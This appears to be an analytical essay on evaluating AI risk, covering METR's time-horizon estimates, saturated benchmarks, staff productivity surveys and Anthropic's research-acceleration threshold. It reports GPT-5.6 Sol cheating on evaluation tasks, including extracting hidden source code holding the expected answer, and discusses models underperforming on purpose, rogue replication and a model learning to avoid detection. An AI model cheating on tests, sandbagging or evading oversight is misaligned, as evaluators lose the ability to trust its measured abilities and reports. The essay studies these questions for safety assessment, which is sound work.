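In the attack on Hugging Face, no single agent needed a horizon as long as the whole attack, because the agents shared the work and most of the successful steps had clear, quick tests of success. This is a reason to doubt the premise that a long attack requires an agent with an equally long horizon. In AI research, the harm may not require an agent to work alone. If people with AI assistants improve models much faster than people without them, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone is ready for them.

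Well-specified tasks are usually easier than real ones, but not always. For example, o1 did better at a file search after METR made the file names meaningless. An agent working outside a benchmark may also have a much larger budget than the benchmark allows, or a person who will solve a CAPTCHA for it.

A test under-elicits a model when the model performs below its ability, either because the scaffold is poor or because the model fails on purpose. If under-elicitation made capable models fail 30% of the time instead of 5%, a failure would lower the assessor's probability that the model is capable only from 20% to 16%.

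Nearly every new model passes a saturated suite, so assessors have no failures to use as evidence that a model is incapable. If 99% of capable models and 95% of incapable ones pass, a pass raises the assessor's probability that a model is capable from 20% to 21%. Horizon estimates also become very imprecise. The interval of 5 to 66 hours that Lee noted for Claude Opus 4.6 spans 3.7 doublings, which is over a year of progress at the current rate.

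If an argument that an agent is safe rests on a false premise, the assessor loses one reason to believe it is safe. That alone does not make the agent dangerous, because to do harm it would still need an opportunity, a reason to act, and whatever abilities the benchmark leaves out.

### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol

METR later summarised its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 as finding that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks through automating AI research or through rogue replication, in which a model copies itself and keeps running outside human control. An argument from inability can support this kind of conclusion. GPT-5's horizon was about three hours on Lee's figures. If rogue replication would take a skilled person a working month (167 hours, an invented threshold), GPT-5's horizon would have to double 5.8 times to reach that length. This would take over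 three years at the doubling time in METR's 2025 paper, but 21 months at the current one.

METR also looked for under-elicitation. According to METR's progress report for that summer, an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, though it also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the measured abilities were not misleading.

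That November, METR extended the conclusion to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated the model's horizon at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, and found no changes to its architecture, training incentives or available actions that mattered for these risks.

By June 2026, time horizons could no longer support this kind of conclusion. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The horizon depended on what METR did with these attempts:

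| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

Going from 11.3 hours to 270 takes 4.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the current rate. METR considered none of the figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. These suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research, so METR did not expect it to enable fully automated AI research.

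This is still an argument from inability, but it relies on a comparison with other models, so it is only as sound as the judgement that those models could not do the harm. It also covers only that harm. About 5% of the agents in July's Hugging Face attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack doesn't contradict METR's conclusion about automated research, but it would have been a mistake to read that conclusion as a general assurance of safety.

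METR found the cheating partly reassuring, because the model did it fairly openly and OpenAI had caught and reported similar behaviour inside the company. A future model that misbehaved much less could worry METR more, since it might have learned to avoid detection.

In November 2025, METR announced that it would regularly assess loss-of-control risk by combining capability tests with extrapolation, information from AI companies and evidence of real-world effects (METR, 2025).

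### Staff surveys and internal scores

Anthropic has drawn on staff surveys as well as tests. Its February 2026 Risk Report used a survey about model use to help assess the risks of automated research. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and thought it did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's objections to the survey included its sample size, its framing and people's difficulty in giving calibrated answers. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the Risk Report covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so its conclusion did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview.

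People may overestimate how much AI helps them. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier gaps between perceived and actual productivity.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal fourfold gain would mean Anthropic found its AI tools as useful as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, meetings included. The post calls this very unlikely.

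In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, and even accurate answers would not show how much faster the company was progressing. If AI made 60% of a researcher's work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the researcher would work only 2.2 times faster overall. The company might gain less if experiments also had to wait for computing power.

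Anthropic has also used benchmark scores for its own models. In the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 (the safety document published with the model), Anthropic estimated that its progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.7. Zvi's account indicates that this figure came from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The estimate therefore rested on internal data, not on a time horizon or employees' reports of their own productivity.

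### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Anthropic set an early-warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that Anthropic planned to have much stronger security and internal monitoring in place by then. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic stated that it had not reached the threshold. But it had become less confident of this because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate, according to Benzinga (2026).

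Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR check how fast its models were improving. METR spent eleven weeks on the work, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It conducted some 15 interviews and had access to internal data on benchmarks, computing and AI use. METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

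Alternative analyses estimated an acceleration of between 1.1 and 2.9 times. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic had been catching up with its rivals or that its models were less tuned to benchmarks. Rodriguez reports that the philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at about 1.4, after attributing part of the rise to a one-off jump from the unusually large training run behind Mythos.

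The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion. Outsiders can't assess that reply because Anthropic redacted so much of METR's evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

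METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if progress was twice as fast as before, it would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. However, Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of the acceleration.

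If METR is right, AI is speeding up real research despite the messiness gap. But people still do much of the work that is hard for agents. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assisted them, and CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. METR's finding is therefore much stronger evidence of faster AI development than of agents that could act alone.

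A horizon score also doesn't show how fast models are improving at work that is hard to measure. METR explicitly limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, and uncutnews.ch's German translation of its report, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, includes METR's warning of further uncertainty about broader and less well-specified ones. An index of gradable tasks would look much the same whether models had started improving twice as fast at all work or only at gradable work.

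The index may also miss progress. METR noted that the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. According to Rodriguez, METR also said that AI's mathematics scores had not started rising much faster, even as AI was helping to solve famous open problems.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low.

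The public version of Anthropic's report put the acceleration below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since declared in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed the threshold.

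### The messiness gap as a safety margin

Suppose an agent's benchmark horizon has just reached the length of some harmful project, but its horizon on real tasks is shorter by a factor of G. The real-task horizon must double log₂ G times before the project is within the agent's reach. For Naam's 33-fold gap, that takes about 18 months at the doubling time Kinniment and colleagues reported. An assessor might be tempted to treat the model as safe for those months.

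But that doubling time comes from METR's task suite, and the margin depends on how fast horizons grow on real tasks. The success rates that OpenAI published for March and October imply that its agents' 50% horizon doubled about every five months and their 80% horizon about every 19 months. The 33-fold gap is also uncertain, and would shrink to between twofold and sevenfold if OpenAI based its estimates of human time on people who already knew the project.

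| Doubling time on real tasks | Twofold gap | Sevenfold gap | 33-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 4 months | 10 months | 18 months |
| 5 months | 5 months | 14 months | 25 months |
| 19 months | 19 months | 4.4 years | 8 years |

The eight-year margin is sensitive to small changes in the measured success rate. If OpenAI's agents had succeeded on 50% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October instead of 46%, their 80% horizon would have doubled every 4.6 months, and a 33-fold gap would close in 23 months.

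Even the benchmark rate depends on the choice of tasks. When METR replaced its original suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. This change alone would cut the margin for a 33-fold gap from 18 months to 15.

Slower growth on real tasks would lengthen the margin and also widen the gap. If benchmark horizons doubled every 3.6 months and real-task horizons every 7.2, a 33-fold gap would give a margin of three years, but after one year the gap would have grown to about 105-fold. If AI-assisted research instead cut the doubling time on real tasks to 1.8 months, the margin would be nine months.

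An average gap may also be wrong for the project that matters. If every step of that project has a clear test of success, G could be close to 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so there would be no margin at any rate of growth.

The gap could also close quickly. Trinh and colleagues trained a model to ask better questions, and the Center for AI Safety improved agents' freelance work by adding a critic. Changes like these can make an existing model better at messy work within days, while its score on well-specified tasks stays the same.

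To support a safety claim, an assessor would need a lower bound on the margin, calculated from the smallest plausible gap for the particular harm and the fastest plausible growth. At METR's current estimate of the growth rate, a twofold gap would close in 3.6 months. METR began its investigation at Anthropic on 12 August and published the results on 5 November, when more than three quarters of that time would have passed.
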